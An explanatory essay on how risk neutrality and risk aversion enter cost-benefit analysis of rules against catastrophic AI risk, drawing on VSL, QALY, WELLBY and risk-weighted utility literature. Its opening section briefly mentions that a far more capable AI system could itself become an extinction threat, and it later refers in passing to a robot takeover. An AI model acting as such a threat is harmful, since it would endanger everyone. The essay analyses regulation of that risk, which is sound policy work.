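# Risk neutrality and risk aversion in cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk regulation

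## What is being weighed when a rule targets an AI catastrophe?

Risk neutrality and risk aversion are attitudes to gambles. A regulator adopts one of them, knowingly or not, whenever she compares the cost of a rule with a harm it may or may not prevent. A rule on artificial intelligence might require safety tests before a developer releases a model, or limit what a developer may train. Its costs are fairly ordinary: money, delay, and useful products that are never released. Its main benefit is a lower chance of an event that has never happened and would kill a very large number of people. If the rule removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a million life-years, an analyst who works with averages values that the same as saving 1,000 life-years for certain. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether she should.

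What counts as a catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay on US federal rulemaking, Phillips-Robins (2022) reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. An existential risk is one that could end the human species. Some researchers think extinction would be far worse than the death of billions, because it would also prevent future generations from existing, but Phillips-Robins treats the two risks together because policies against one generally guard against the other. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) describes two ways AI could lead to such an outcome. People could use an AI system to design a virus much deadlier than smallpox, or a system far more capable than humans could become the threat.

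Nobody can estimate the probability of either from past cases. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the whole field lacks frequency data and relies on heavy assumptions, simulations and specialist opinion. Jones cites a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, covering more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and the mean was above 10%. Jones does not use these opinions directly, and his baseline is a 1% risk over roughly a decade.

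### Three ways to add up the effects of a rule

Cost-benefit analysis measures everything in money. The analyst estimates what each person would pay for a change, or what payment would make her accept it, and adds up the sums. If the total is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, though nobody has to make the payment (Hammitt 2022, *Prevention, Treatment, and Palliative Care*). A dollar counts the same whoever receives it, which gives richer people more weight because they can pay more for safety. Analysts often suppress this effect by using one common value for everybody. For deaths, this is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people give up for a small cut in their own risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. US agencies use about $10 million or more.

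Cost-effectiveness analysis expresses health benefits in units of health rather than money. The analyst divides the cost of a measure by the health it produces, often in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0. The term is broader in US rulemaking, where an agency sets a target in advance, such as a level of emissions, and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Applied to AI, this could show which safety measure achieves a given cut in catastrophic risk for the least money, but not whether the cut is worth the cost.

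A social welfare function is a rule that ranks policies based on everyone's wellbeing. The utilitarian version adds up wellbeing and ignores its distribution. Prioritarian versions first apply a function to each person's wellbeing that rises more and more slowly, so a gain to someone badly off counts for more than an equal gain to someone well off. Both need a measure of wellbeing that is comparable between people, and Hammitt acknowledges that the analyst has to assume one because there is no objective measure. He also assumes anonymity in all the frameworks he compares, which means the ranking of policies would stay the same if two people swapped circumstances.

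### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

A person can choose between $450 for certain and a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing. The expected value of the toss is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability: 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500. A risk-neutral person values the toss at $500 and takes it. Someone who prefers the sure $450 is risk-averse in money, because she values the toss below its expected value.

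In everyday speech, a risk-averse person is someone who dislikes danger. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) warn in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* that, in this sense, the claim that risk-averse people pay more to avoid death is a tautology. The claim can be false under the technical definition, which concerns how widely outcomes spread around their average.

Someone who takes a sure $450 over a coin toss for $1,000 gives up $50 in expected money, usually because the first $450 does more for her than the next $550 would. Economists call this diminishing marginal value and use a number, η, to measure how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. At η = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing; at higher values, each successive doubling adds less. She can therefore be risk-averse about money but risk-neutral about her own wellbeing,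 choosing the sure $450 because it gives her higher wellbeing on average than the coin toss.

Thoma (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, gives a case in which that explanation fails. A healthy woman in her eighties learns that she has a condition that will end her life after a short illness. One option delays the illness by 45 months for certain. The other offers a 50% chance of 100 more good months and a 50% chance of none. Thoma stipulates that the woman values every month equally, so the gamble is worth 50 months on average, but she may still choose the certain 45. Diminishing value cannot explain that choice. It reflects pure risk aversion, which is the risk aversion that remains after the outcomes have been measured by how much the person values them. Thoma thinks that many people would choose this way and that few observers would call them irrational.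 She also grants that in more realistic settings the ninetieth month may well matter less than the first, so the two motives are hard to separate in practice.

### Where an attitude to risk gets in

An analyst can take a stand on risk at four points, and some of them are easy to miss.

The first step in a cost-benefit analysis, before adding anything up, is to establish what a chance of living longer is worth to the person who has it. In *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, Bommier and Villeneuve (2008) point out that the standard model behind the value of life, which goes back to Menahem Yaari in 1965, implicitly assumes that people are risk neutral about how long they live. When they relax this assumption, they estimate that current practice gives too little weight to protecting the young.

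Risk aversion can also enter through the way wellbeing is summed across people. Suppose one policy gives a person a wellbeing of 50 for certain and a second gives her an even chance of 100 or 0. The utilitarian total is the same for both. A prioritarian who judges *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, transforms the person's expected wellbeing, which is 50 in either case, and is also indifferent. A prioritarian who judges *ex post*, by the wellbeing people end up with, transforms each outcome before averaging. If the transformation is the square root, the certain policy scores about 7.1 and the gamble scores 5. Concern for the badly off has produced risk aversion about wellbeing, even though the person herself is indifferent between the two policies. A regulator could also have a different preference, catastrophe aversion, which treats many deaths in one event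 as worse than the same expected number spread over separate events.

Analysts discount later benefits by a yearly rate, and at 3% a life-year a century from now counts for about a nineteenth of one today. In the formula economists usually take from Frank Ramsey, this rate depends partly on η, which measures aversion to gambles over consumption, so the choice of η also affects how much the future counts. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* starts with a zero rate because it weighs all generations equally, then tests positive rates.

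Averaging over possible outcomes requires probabilities, and the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins discusses, hold that putting numbers on catastrophic pandemics or a takeover by robots misleads everyone. Some writers conclude that regulators should take precautions against the worst case whatever its probability. Phillips-Robins disagrees because a pedestrian at a crossing must walk or wait, and either way she acts as if she had judged the odds. So does a regulator who declines to estimate a risk and then does nothing. This shows that regulators cannot avoid acting on some implied probability, but not that the probability is accurate. An analyst who leans towards the gloomier estimates may look risk-averse, but she is responding to ignorance of the odds and could still be neutral about gambles whose odds are known.

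### Paying to lower a risk and accepting a risk for gain

People arguing about AI catastrophe tend to conflate how much to pay to lower a risk with how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. Jones has written a paper on each question and calls the two complementary.

His spending paper assumes that developers will build advanced AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (1% × $10 million), more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. How much a government should spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

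In the acceptance problem, stopping is an option, and the risk is weighed against AI's benefits. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, written about the danger from particle-collider experiments, argues that no risk is worth taking without some benefit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. With η = 1, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries about a 1-in-3 chance that everyone dies. With η = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and with η = 3 the acceptable risk falls to 2%. When η exceeds 1, the wellbeing that consumption can bring has a ceiling, so even unlimited riches add a limited amount, while extinction takes away everything. Jones says that he made up the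 risk figures. He also finds an important exception when AI lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

Jones's planner maximises expected welfare. The planner's caution comes entirely from the diminishing value of consumption, not from pure risk aversion, so a regulator could be risk-neutral about welfare and still refuse most of the gamble.

One might expect more risk aversion to raise the amount worth paying for safety in the same dependable way. Crainich, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2013), in *The Value of Risk Reduction*, show that it need not. Paying for protection lowers the chance of a loss, but it leaves the payer poorer if the loss comes anyway, which is when she can least spare the money. Let her wealth be x₁ if all goes well and x₀ after the loss, let p be the probability of the loss, and let u be the value she puts on wealth. Her willingness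 to pay, per unit of probability removed, is

[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] / [p·u′(x₀) + (1 − p)·u′(x₁)].

The numerator is how much worse off the loss would leave her. The denominator is the expected value of u′, which is how much one more dollar is worth to her. Greater risk aversion changes both.

Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 10% chance of losing half of it. By this formula, each percentage point off that chance is worth $500 to her if she is risk-neutral, about $770 if η = 2 and about $915 if η = 5, but only about $550 if η = 10 and $260 if η = 20. Economists seldom use values of η as high as the last two, so the drop matters mainly because it shows that no general law links risk aversion to spending on safety. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt reached a similar conclusion about the risk of death, where survival as well as wealth is at stake. In *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk*,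 the later journal version of their paper, they found that the effect of aversion to financial risk on the VSL is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions.

A particular model can still give a clear answer. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models both whether to build the AI and how much consumption to give up to remove its risk. At η = 1, the planner would give up 70% of yearly consumption or more to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At higher values, she would either not build the AI or give up almost all consumption to remove the risk. In this model, a higher η favours caution in both decisions. Crainich and colleagues' result is a reason to check that this holds in other models before relying on it.

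### Expected welfare and deference

The case for expected welfare begins with impartiality. Each unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever enjoys it, and the analyst weights it only by its probability. Glynn and Lomas, in *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality*, trace the risk-neutral decision maker of health economics to this kind of premise, that a QALY is a QALY whoever gains it. The method is also consistent. As Hammitt notes, a utilitarian analyst gets the same answer whether she averages each person's prospects and then adds across people, or adds across people in each outcome and then averages. The prioritarian in the earlier example had to pick an order, and the choice changed her verdict. The case is also stronger when many people face independent risks. If 10,000 women like Thoma's patient took the gamble, with independent chances, together they would gain about 500,000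 good months instead of 450,000, with almost no chance of doing worse in total.

Those who favour deference answer that all 10,000 people might have preferred the sure 45 months. Thoma observes that health economists take care to find out how people value states of health, but then impose risk neutrality on them without asking, which she calls "pure risk paternalism". On her view, the small spread in the total does not help the individual, who faces a large spread in the only life she has. Respect for persons would mean using their own attitudes to risk, or at least telling decision makers what risks each person bears. Thoma acknowledges the difficulty that what people want for their own health may differ from what they want from public policy.

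Thoma's cases are medical. In an AI catastrophe, by contrast, everyone's fate would depend on the same event, so the risks would not average out over a population and defenders of expected welfare could not use the argument from large numbers. It would also be harder to defer to people's own attitudes to risk. When patients' attitudes differ, Thoma can suggest offering several treatments and letting each patient choose with her doctor. But people cannot each choose their own level of extinction risk, so a regulator who wants to defer to the public must first decide whose attitude to follow.

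## Where do QALYs, wellbeing years and money values take a stand on risk?

Health economists and treasury officials have usually made some of a regulator's decisions about risk before she compares two rules, because they chose how to turn illness, dissatisfaction and death into numbers. For each measure, they estimate values for individuals from surveys or from the choices people make at work and in shops, then add up the results over a population. A person's attitude to risk can change the individual values without affecting how the analyst adds them up.

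### Three ways to weigh a year of illness

To count QALYs, an analyst needs a weight for each state of health, such as life with chronic back pain. Bleichrodt and Johannesson's *The Validity of QALYs* explains three ways to find these weights and reports a test of them on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam.

On a visual rating scale, the respondent marks where a health state belongs on a line from 0 (immediate death) to 100 (full health). She gives nothing up and faces no gamble, so her rating doesn't reflect her attitude to risk. The ratings are also hard to interpret. Each student answered one of two versions of the questionnaire, with different other health states to rate. The two groups gave the milder back-pain state significantly different ratings, which suggests that people judge a state partly by comparing it with the others they are asked to rate.

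In a time trade-off, the respondent compares a number of years in the impaired state with a smaller number of years in full health. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until the respondent has no preference, and the weight is the healthy years divided by the impaired ones. The respondent has to give up years of life for better health, but neither option involves risk.

The standard gamble involves risk. The respondent chooses between, say, ten years in the impaired state for certain and a treatment that gives her ten healthy years with probability p and otherwise kills her immediately. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference, and that p becomes the impaired state's weight. Someone who dislikes gambling with her life will demand a high p, which gives the impaired state a higher weight than a time trade-off would.

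Suppose a woman considers ten impaired years equal to eight healthy ones. Time trade-off gives the impaired years a weight of 8/10 = 0.80. Suppose also that when she faces risk, she maximises the expected value of her QALYs raised to the power 0.74. The ten impaired years then score 8^0.74, about 4.66, ten healthy years score 10^0.74, about 5.50, and immediate death scores 0. In the standard gamble, she chooses between the ten impaired years for certain and a probability p of ten healthy years, with immediate death otherwise. She is indifferent when p × 5.50 = 4.66, so the weight is 0.8^0.74, or about 0.85. Her view of the impairment is the same in both methods, and the second weight is higher because it also reflects her reluctance to risk losing those years. An analyst who multiplies it by ten would count the impaired years as 8.5 QALYs, even though she considers them equal to eight healthy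 years.

The students in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's study showed the same pattern. For the milder state, over ten years, they gave an average weight of 0.79 by time trade-off and 0.90 by standard gamble. For a worse state, with moderate to severe pain, the averages were 0.59 and 0.70. If the gap comes only from risk attitude, these averages imply a power of about 0.47 for the milder state and 0.67 for the worse one. Both powers are below 1, which means risk aversion over life-years, but no single power fits both states.

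The choice of method affects how policies compare. With a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.80, curing the back pain adds 0.15 QALYs a year instead of 0.20, while saving the life of someone who has it adds 0.85 instead of 0.80. Weights from standard gambles therefore make a rule against mass death somewhat more attractive relative to a programme for chronic pain, for reasons unrelated to how many people might die together.

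### When do expected QALYs match a person's choices?

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, wanted a way to score treatments for heart and kidney disease when patients must trade length of life against health. They assumed that the patient maximises expected utility, meaning she scores every outcome and picks the option with the highest average score. Those scores are QALYs only if her preferences meet three conditions.

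One condition is mutual utility independence, which means that her choices between gambles over health do not depend on how long she has to live, and her choices between gambles over length of life do not depend on her health. Another is constant proportional trade-off. If she would give up ten impaired years for eight healthy ones, she would also give up 20 for 16. Finally, she must be risk-neutral over life-years, so that with her health held fixed, she values an even chance of 10 or 30 years the same as 20 years for certain.

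Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that risk neutrality does nearly all the work. Their proof is short. Let U(Q,T) be the score of living T years in a constant state of health Q and then dying. If the patient is risk-neutral over life-years in every state of health, the graph of U against T is a straight line for each state:

U(Q,T) = C(Q) + V(Q)·T.

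They then add what they call the zero-condition: if a person has no time left to live, it makes no difference which state of health she spends it in. All the lines must therefore start from the same point, so C is the same for every state. Subtracting it changes none of her choices, which leaves

U(Q,T) = V(Q)·T.

This is the QALY formula, with V(Q) as the health weight. Conversely, anyone whose choices follow expected QALYs must be risk-neutral over life-years. Hardly anyone would dispute the zero-condition, so whether QALYs represent individual preferences depends mainly on whether people are risk-neutral over life-years. The time trade-off method contains no gamble, but Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues note in *The Zero-Condition* that it rests on the same assumption.

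Most studies find that people are not risk-neutral over life-years. Bleichrodt and Johannesson mention one exception, a study by John Miyamoto and Stephen Eraker in which the hypothetical average respondent was risk-neutral but few of the actual respondents were. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that QALYs can at best approximate people's preferences, when those people are not too far from risk-neutral.

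Analysts often discount future years of life, which introduces some risk aversion even if no one has asked patients about risk. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an even chance of 40 more years or none is worth about the same as 14 years for certain, although the average is 20. A person who is risk-neutral over discounted years is therefore risk-averse over undiscounted years.

All of this concerns one person's length of life. To evaluate a policy, the analyst adds up QALYs across people in each possible outcome, then averages the totals, weighting each by its probability. Bleichrodt and colleagues explain that analysts usually count every life-year equally to keep this arithmetic manageable. That assumption does not follow from their theorem, which neither supports nor rules out catastrophe aversion. Even if every weight came from a very cautious person's answers to a standard gamble, the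 analyst would still be risk-neutral about how many people die.

### Points of life satisfaction

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) draws on a question that Britain's Office for National Statistics has put to a large sample since 2011: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". A policy that raises one person's answer by one point for one year produces one WELLBY. With several possible outcomes, the expected total is

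Σ (probability of the outcome) × Σ (life satisfaction of each person in each year).

Neither sum has a term for risk. An even chance of living at a life satisfaction of 4 or 8 counts the same as living at 6 for certain, and nobody has asked the person which she would prefer. A rise from 2 to 3 also counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9. Anxiety about AI may already lower the life satisfaction people report, and a rule that reassured them would then get credit for reducing their worry rather than the danger itself. That credit could be large when the danger is small, or zero when people have not noticed a serious danger.

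The Treasury recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY, the midpoint of a range. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, officials preferred a range to a single estimate and chose a linear conversion, so ten points are worth exactly ten times as much as one. *Measuring life satisfaction*, from the British housing charity HACT, gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The low end keeps the WELLBY as consistent as possible with the value of a QALY in the Green Book, the government's manual for appraising policies. The high end comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction, which relies on a cautious estimate of how much income raises it. The manual's current edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, covers the appraisal of regulations and leaves many topics to supplementary guidance, so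 a British regulator could in principle count the benefits of an AI rule in WELLBYs.

According to the same guidance, extra income adds less to wellbeing as income rises, which is the pattern η describes. Using £13,000 for everyone leaves this out, because it treats a pound as worth the same number of points to rich and poor.

A bigger difficulty is that the scale does not show how any answer compares with being dead. It shows how living people compare with one another and, with enough data, how much bereavement or illness lowers their answers. Zero means complete dissatisfaction, and a person who answers 1 may still very much want to live. QALYs avoid this problem because respondents to a standard gamble compare each state with death directly.

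To count a death in WELLBYs, an analyst has to decide which point on the scale is as good as not being alive, which life-satisfaction surveys can't determine. If a woman would have lived another 40 years at 7 out of 10, her death is a loss of 280 WELLBYs when that point is 0 and 200 when it is 2. At £13,000 per WELLBY and without discounting, the loss is £3.6 million or £2.6 million. For a rule meant to prevent millions of deaths, choosing 2 instead of 0 lowers the estimated benefit by more than a quarter.

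### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

Economists estimate the VSL from choices that do involve risk. They look at the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, or ask people what they would pay for a safer product. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

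Let w be a person's wealth and p her risk of dying. Let u be the value she puts on wealth if she lives and v the value she puts on leaving it to others if she dies. Her VSL is

[u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)·u′(w) + p·v′(w)].

This has the same form as Crainich and colleagues' formula, with death in place of a financial loss. Her payment therefore depends on her attitude to financial risk, although greater aversion does not necessarily raise it. The standard model leaves out her attitude to gambles over length of life, so her payment does not reflect it.

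Economists measure the VSL on tiny risks partly because those are the risks people trade for money. Few jobs, for example, carry a 10% chance of death. Tiny risks also give a stable figure. The payment for a tiny risk is small compared with the person's wealth, so another dollar is worth nearly the same to her before and after she pays. Halving the risk therefore roughly halves the payment, and the payment divided by the risk stays about the same.

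For large risks it does not. Suppose a woman has $2 million, including her future earnings, and her η is 2. She does not care about money after her death, and her VSL for tiny risks is $10 million. Her choices are as follows.

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
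| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $1 million | No sum is enough |

Multiplying the VSL by the risk of death is off by about 5% when the risk is 1%, as in Jones's spending paper. At 10%, it overstates by half what a person would pay to remove the risk, because she has only $2 million and each dollar she gives up hurts more than the one before. It also understates what she would need to be paid to accept the risk, because the benefit of extra money has a ceiling when η is above 1. Above a risk of 1 in 6, no payment would be enough.

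The budget limit applies to large cuts in risk, but a high starting risk raises what someone will pay even for a small cut. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect: someone who will probably die soon has less reason to save her money, so she will pay more for any improvement in her chances. In the formula, if money is worthless to her after death, the denominator shrinks to (1 − p)·u′(w). The woman in the table would pay $10 million per unit of risk when her risk is near zero, about $11 million when it is 10%, and $20 million when it is 50%. A 1-in-10,000 cut is therefore worth $1,000 to her in the first case and $2,000 in the last, although she values her life no more.

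The dead-anyway effect is weaker for people who want to leave money to their children, because money still has some value to them after they die. In an extinction nobody inherits anything, so even a devoted parent would have no reason to hold money back for their children. The dead-anyway effect raises the rate people will pay for risk reduction, while the budget limit lowers it. The balance depends on the starting risk and the size of the cut, so an analyst cannot correct the VSL with a single factor.

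Agencies multiply their common VSL by the expected number of deaths. People's caution about their own risk may have helped set the VSL, but the agency is risk-neutral about the number of deaths, just like an analyst who adds up QALYs.

### Putting risk attitudes back into the health measures

*Evaluation of Medical Technologies with Uncertain Benefits* (Lakdawalla and Phelps, 2019) revises the standard model of cost-effectiveness analysis. In that model, a person's utility in a given period is the value of her consumption multiplied by her quality of life, H, which runs from 0 to 1, so she is risk-neutral over quality of life. The paper's method, now known as generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), replaces H with a function W(H) that can curve. If W flattens out as health improves, a sick person gains more from a small improvement than a healthy one does.

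Let K be the amount a payer will spend on one ordinary QALY. When the patient's health without treatment is known, the GRACE formulas for one period combine into

value of the treatment = K × [p₁·E W(H₁) − p₀·W(H₀)] / W(H*).

Here p₁ and H₁ are the chance of survival and the quality of life with treatment, and p₀ and H₀ are the same without it. E is the average over uncertain results, and H* is the person's health before the illness, including any lasting disability. If W(H) = H and H* = 1, the formula gives ordinary QALYs multiplied by K. The method still assumes expected utility, so a curve in W can reflect either diminishing value or pure risk aversion, with no way to tell which. It also keeps utility proportional to the chance of survival, which Lakdawalla and Phelps justify by noting that most of health economics does the same.

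An analyst needs to know the shape of W to use the method. Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2023) estimated it in *Risk Preferences Over Health* by surveying 1,144 members of a nationally representative American panel. Respondents imagined that they were 40 years old and that their health, normally 100, had fallen to some lower level. They chose between two treatments that would determine their health for one year, after which it would return to 100. One treatment led to a known level of health, and the other gave even chances of two levels, such as 20 and 40. The researchers varied the known level and noted where each person switched treatments. Someone who preferred the gamble to a certain 24 but preferred a certain 27 to the gamble valued the gamble at about 25.5. That is below the gamble's average of 30, so the person was risk-averse.

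Each respondent answered 13 such questions. The researchers dropped 397 people who skipped the questions or always picked the same kind of treatment in the last seven, because their answers did not show where they would switch. The remaining 747 were more likely to have a degree than most of those excluded, so the final sample represents the country less well than the panel does.

The researchers fitted the curve W(H) = 1 − exp(−2.62 × H^2.18). They express risk aversion as a coefficient that is 0 for a risk-neutral person and negative for someone who likes gambles. On this curve, the coefficient is −1.14 when health is 0.1, passes through zero at 0.485, and reaches 3.35 at 0.9. At perfect health it is 4.51, which Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2024) also report in the journal version. The negative values mean that people in very poor health would rather gamble on a large improvement than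 take a small certain one. When the researchers forced the coefficient to be the same at every level of health, they got 0.28, within the range of an earlier Dutch study, but only about a fifth of respondents fitted that pattern.

On these estimates, a small health improvement is worth about 3.4 times as much to someone whose health is 0.5 as to someone in nearly perfect health. Mulligan and colleagues calculate that standard analysis overvalues treatments for the mildest illnesses by a factor of more than two.

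GRACE's corrections for risk aversion make no difference to the value of preventing sudden death among healthy people. Health is 1 before the event and 1 for everyone who survives it, so W(1) appears in every term of the formula and cancels, leaving K × (p₁ − p₀), the same value an ordinary QALY analysis would give. A higher coefficient of risk aversion would not change this, because GRACE corrects for gambles over quality of life and a catastrophe is mostly a gamble over survival. The survey could not have measured attitudes to catastrophic risk either, because all its gambles had even odds, the worst outcome was a year at 20 out of 100, and nobody else's life was at stake.

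The risk-adjusted QALY, which goes back to Pliskin and colleagues, does cover length of life. It keeps mutual utility independence and constant proportional trade-off but drops risk neutrality, so the score of T years in health state Q becomes

[T × W(Q)]^r,

where W(Q) is now the time trade-off weight. The woman whose utility was her QALYs to the power 0.74 had preferences of this kind. If r is written as 1 − γ, then γ measures risk aversion over life-years, and hers is 0.26. She would value the gamble that Thoma describes, an even chance of 100 good months or none, at about 39 months, and so would take the certain 45. As with GRACE, the formula cannot separate diminishing value from pure risk aversion.

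Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested the two remaining conditions on their students. Constant proportional trade-off held up well on average, but utility independence failed, as the standard-gamble weight for the milder state fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when they asked about 30 years instead of ten. Only ten of the 172 students met both conditions exactly, though 118 did once the researchers allowed for imprecise answers. Some allowance seems fair for people who had never thought about such choices. This one is generous, because most students had not said how unsure they were and the researchers assigned them a typical margin.

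For small risks of death, the adjustment is modest. Suppose a healthy person expects 40 more years and faces a 1% chance of losing them all. If she is risk-neutral, she would give up 0.4 years for certain to remove that risk. With γ = 0.26, she would give up about 0.54 years, a third more. The figure depends only on her own prospects, so it is the same whether she alone faces the danger or everyone else does too.

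## Should the affected people's own risk attitudes govern?

An analyst who has measured a patient's attitude to risk still has to decide whether to use it. Thoma thinks the analyst should use it, or at least have a good reason for ignoring it.

Thoma's argument starts from what health economists do. They ask people how bad an illness is and adopt the average answer, even if they disagree with it. They do not ask people how much risk is worth taking to cure it, and instead average over the possible results. Thoma calls this pure risk paternalism.

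Choosing the treatment with the highest average benefit can lead to a choice that every patient would reject. In one of Thoma's examples, two treatments cost the same. Treatment A adds 2 QALYs for certain, while treatment B has a 50% chance of adding 5 and otherwise adds nothing. B adds more on average, at 2.5 QALYs. But the woman with back pain, who maximised the expected value of her QALYs raised to the power 0.74, would narrowly prefer A, because 2^0.74 is about 1.67 and half of 5^0.74 is about 1.65. If all the patients were like her, a policy-maker who went by the average would fund B even though every patient preferred A.

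Thoma also cites a real example, a 1997 study in which Cher, Miyamoto and Lenert compared surgery with waiting as treatments for an enlarged prostate. Their patient was an otherwise healthy, sexually active man of 70. Surgery was dangerous, but it could relieve his symptoms at once and might spare him a riskier operation later. Waiting avoided the immediate danger, and the condition sometimes clears up on its own. Surgery scored higher when the researchers assumed risk neutrality, but waiting scored higher when they assumed mild to moderate risk aversion. However, their measure, like other risk-adjusted QALYs, cannot rule out that the patient simply cared less about later QALYs.

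Researchers disagree about how risk-averse people are about their own health. Attema and colleagues (2016) studied how people value quality of life. They used prospect theory, which describes people as weighting probabilities unevenly and minding losses more than they enjoy gains. Thoma cites their work as evidence that people do not weight probabilities neutrally in health choices, and that more of them are risk-averse than risk-seeking. In *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016) call people's risk aversion about their own health "very slight" and advise policy-makers to ignore it. A later survey by Mulligan and colleagues may help explain the disagreement. Their respondents were strongly risk-averse near full health but liked gambles when very ill, so their average risk aversion across both states could look small.

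### Defences of neutrality in medicine and in a catastrophe

Some economists treat departures from risk neutrality as mistakes to correct. According to Thoma's *Merely Means Paternalist?* (2023), they fit prospect theory to a person's choices, keep the part that represents how much she values each outcome, and discard the uneven weights on probabilities and the extra weight on losses. They then find the option with the highest expected value. They say this helps people pursue their own goals. Thoma objects that it makes everyone risk-neutral about what they value, though expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, does not require this. A person who scores each outcome by the square root of her QALYs will choose the certain 2 QALYs (a score of 1.41) over the even chance of 5 (an expected score of 1.12) without violating the theory.

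Correcting for bias is easier to justify for people's beliefs about risk than for their attitudes toward it. As Barnsley and colleagues note, people tend to overestimate the chance of very unlikely events. A regulator can replace a citizen's guess about the probability of an AI catastrophe with a better estimate and still apply the citizen's own attitude to a risk of that size.

Health economists more often defend risk neutrality on the grounds that independent gambles by thousands of patients add up to a nearly certain total. Barnsley and colleagues apply this reasoning across funding decisions, likening Britain's National Health Service to an insurer that pools the risks of many treatments. They conclude that committees at NICE, which advises the service on what to fund, should be risk-neutral. Thoma replies that health matters because it is good for particular people, and that a reliable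 total does not show that a treatment served each of them well.

Suppose instead that the doubt is about the drug itself, so that treatment B works either for all of 10,000 patients or for none. The average gain is still 25,000 QALYs, as with independent results, but there is now an even chance of gaining nothing. A health service might accept that risk too, because it funds hundreds of other drugs whose results do not depend on this one. Extinction is different because it would end all the other programmes as well. Pooling risks across programmes therefore cannot justify risk neutrality about AI catastrophe. This does not in itself justify risk aversion, so giving the catastrophe extra weight requires a further argument.

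Another defence of risk-neutral analysis is that analysts should estimate the expected health gain and leave ministers to decide how cautious to be, just as ministers decide how much health to trade for other goals. Thoma doubts that the work divides this way, because caution is usually a way of pursuing health and not a separate goal. Even if ministers did treat caution as a separate goal, they would need figures that only the analysts have. NICE asks for estimates of how uncertain the overall result is, but not of the risks each patient faces.

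The arrangement works better for a catastrophe than for a prostate operation. When one event would kill nearly everyone, each person's risk of dying in it is close to the probability of the event. A minister who knows that probability and the number of deaths can therefore apply whatever attitude to risk she thinks right. She can't if the analyst reports only the expected number of deaths.

A regulator could also argue that risk neutrality is one of several reasonable attitudes and that she is free to pick any of them. Thoma finds this arbitrary where lives are at stake, and also rejects the idea that neutrality is a fair compromise between cautious and adventurous people, since the cautious seem to be more numerous. Because a rule on AI imposes one level of risk on everyone, it must override some people's attitudes. This makes an agreed convention more attractive than it is in medicine,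 but that convention could equally well be mildly risk-averse.

### How to write down an attitude to risk

To use people's attitudes, an analyst has to separate them from how much people value each outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak does this with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, which Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, applies to public policy. Order the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let u be the value the person puts on each. Then

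REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(pₖ) × [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)], summed from k = 2 to n.

Here pₖ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as xₖ. The person is sure to do at least as well as the worst outcome, so she counts that outcome in full. She then adds each improvement, weighted by r(pₖ), where r is her risk function. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, improvements count for less and she is risk-averse.

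Buchak imagines someone offered a job at a new company. The company has a 20% chance of failing (worth 1 to her), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). The job's expected utility is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. If her risk function is r(p) = p², she replaces each probability p in that sum with p² and values the job at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10. She would therefore choose a secure job worth 3.5 instead, although a risk-neutral person with the same values would join the new company.

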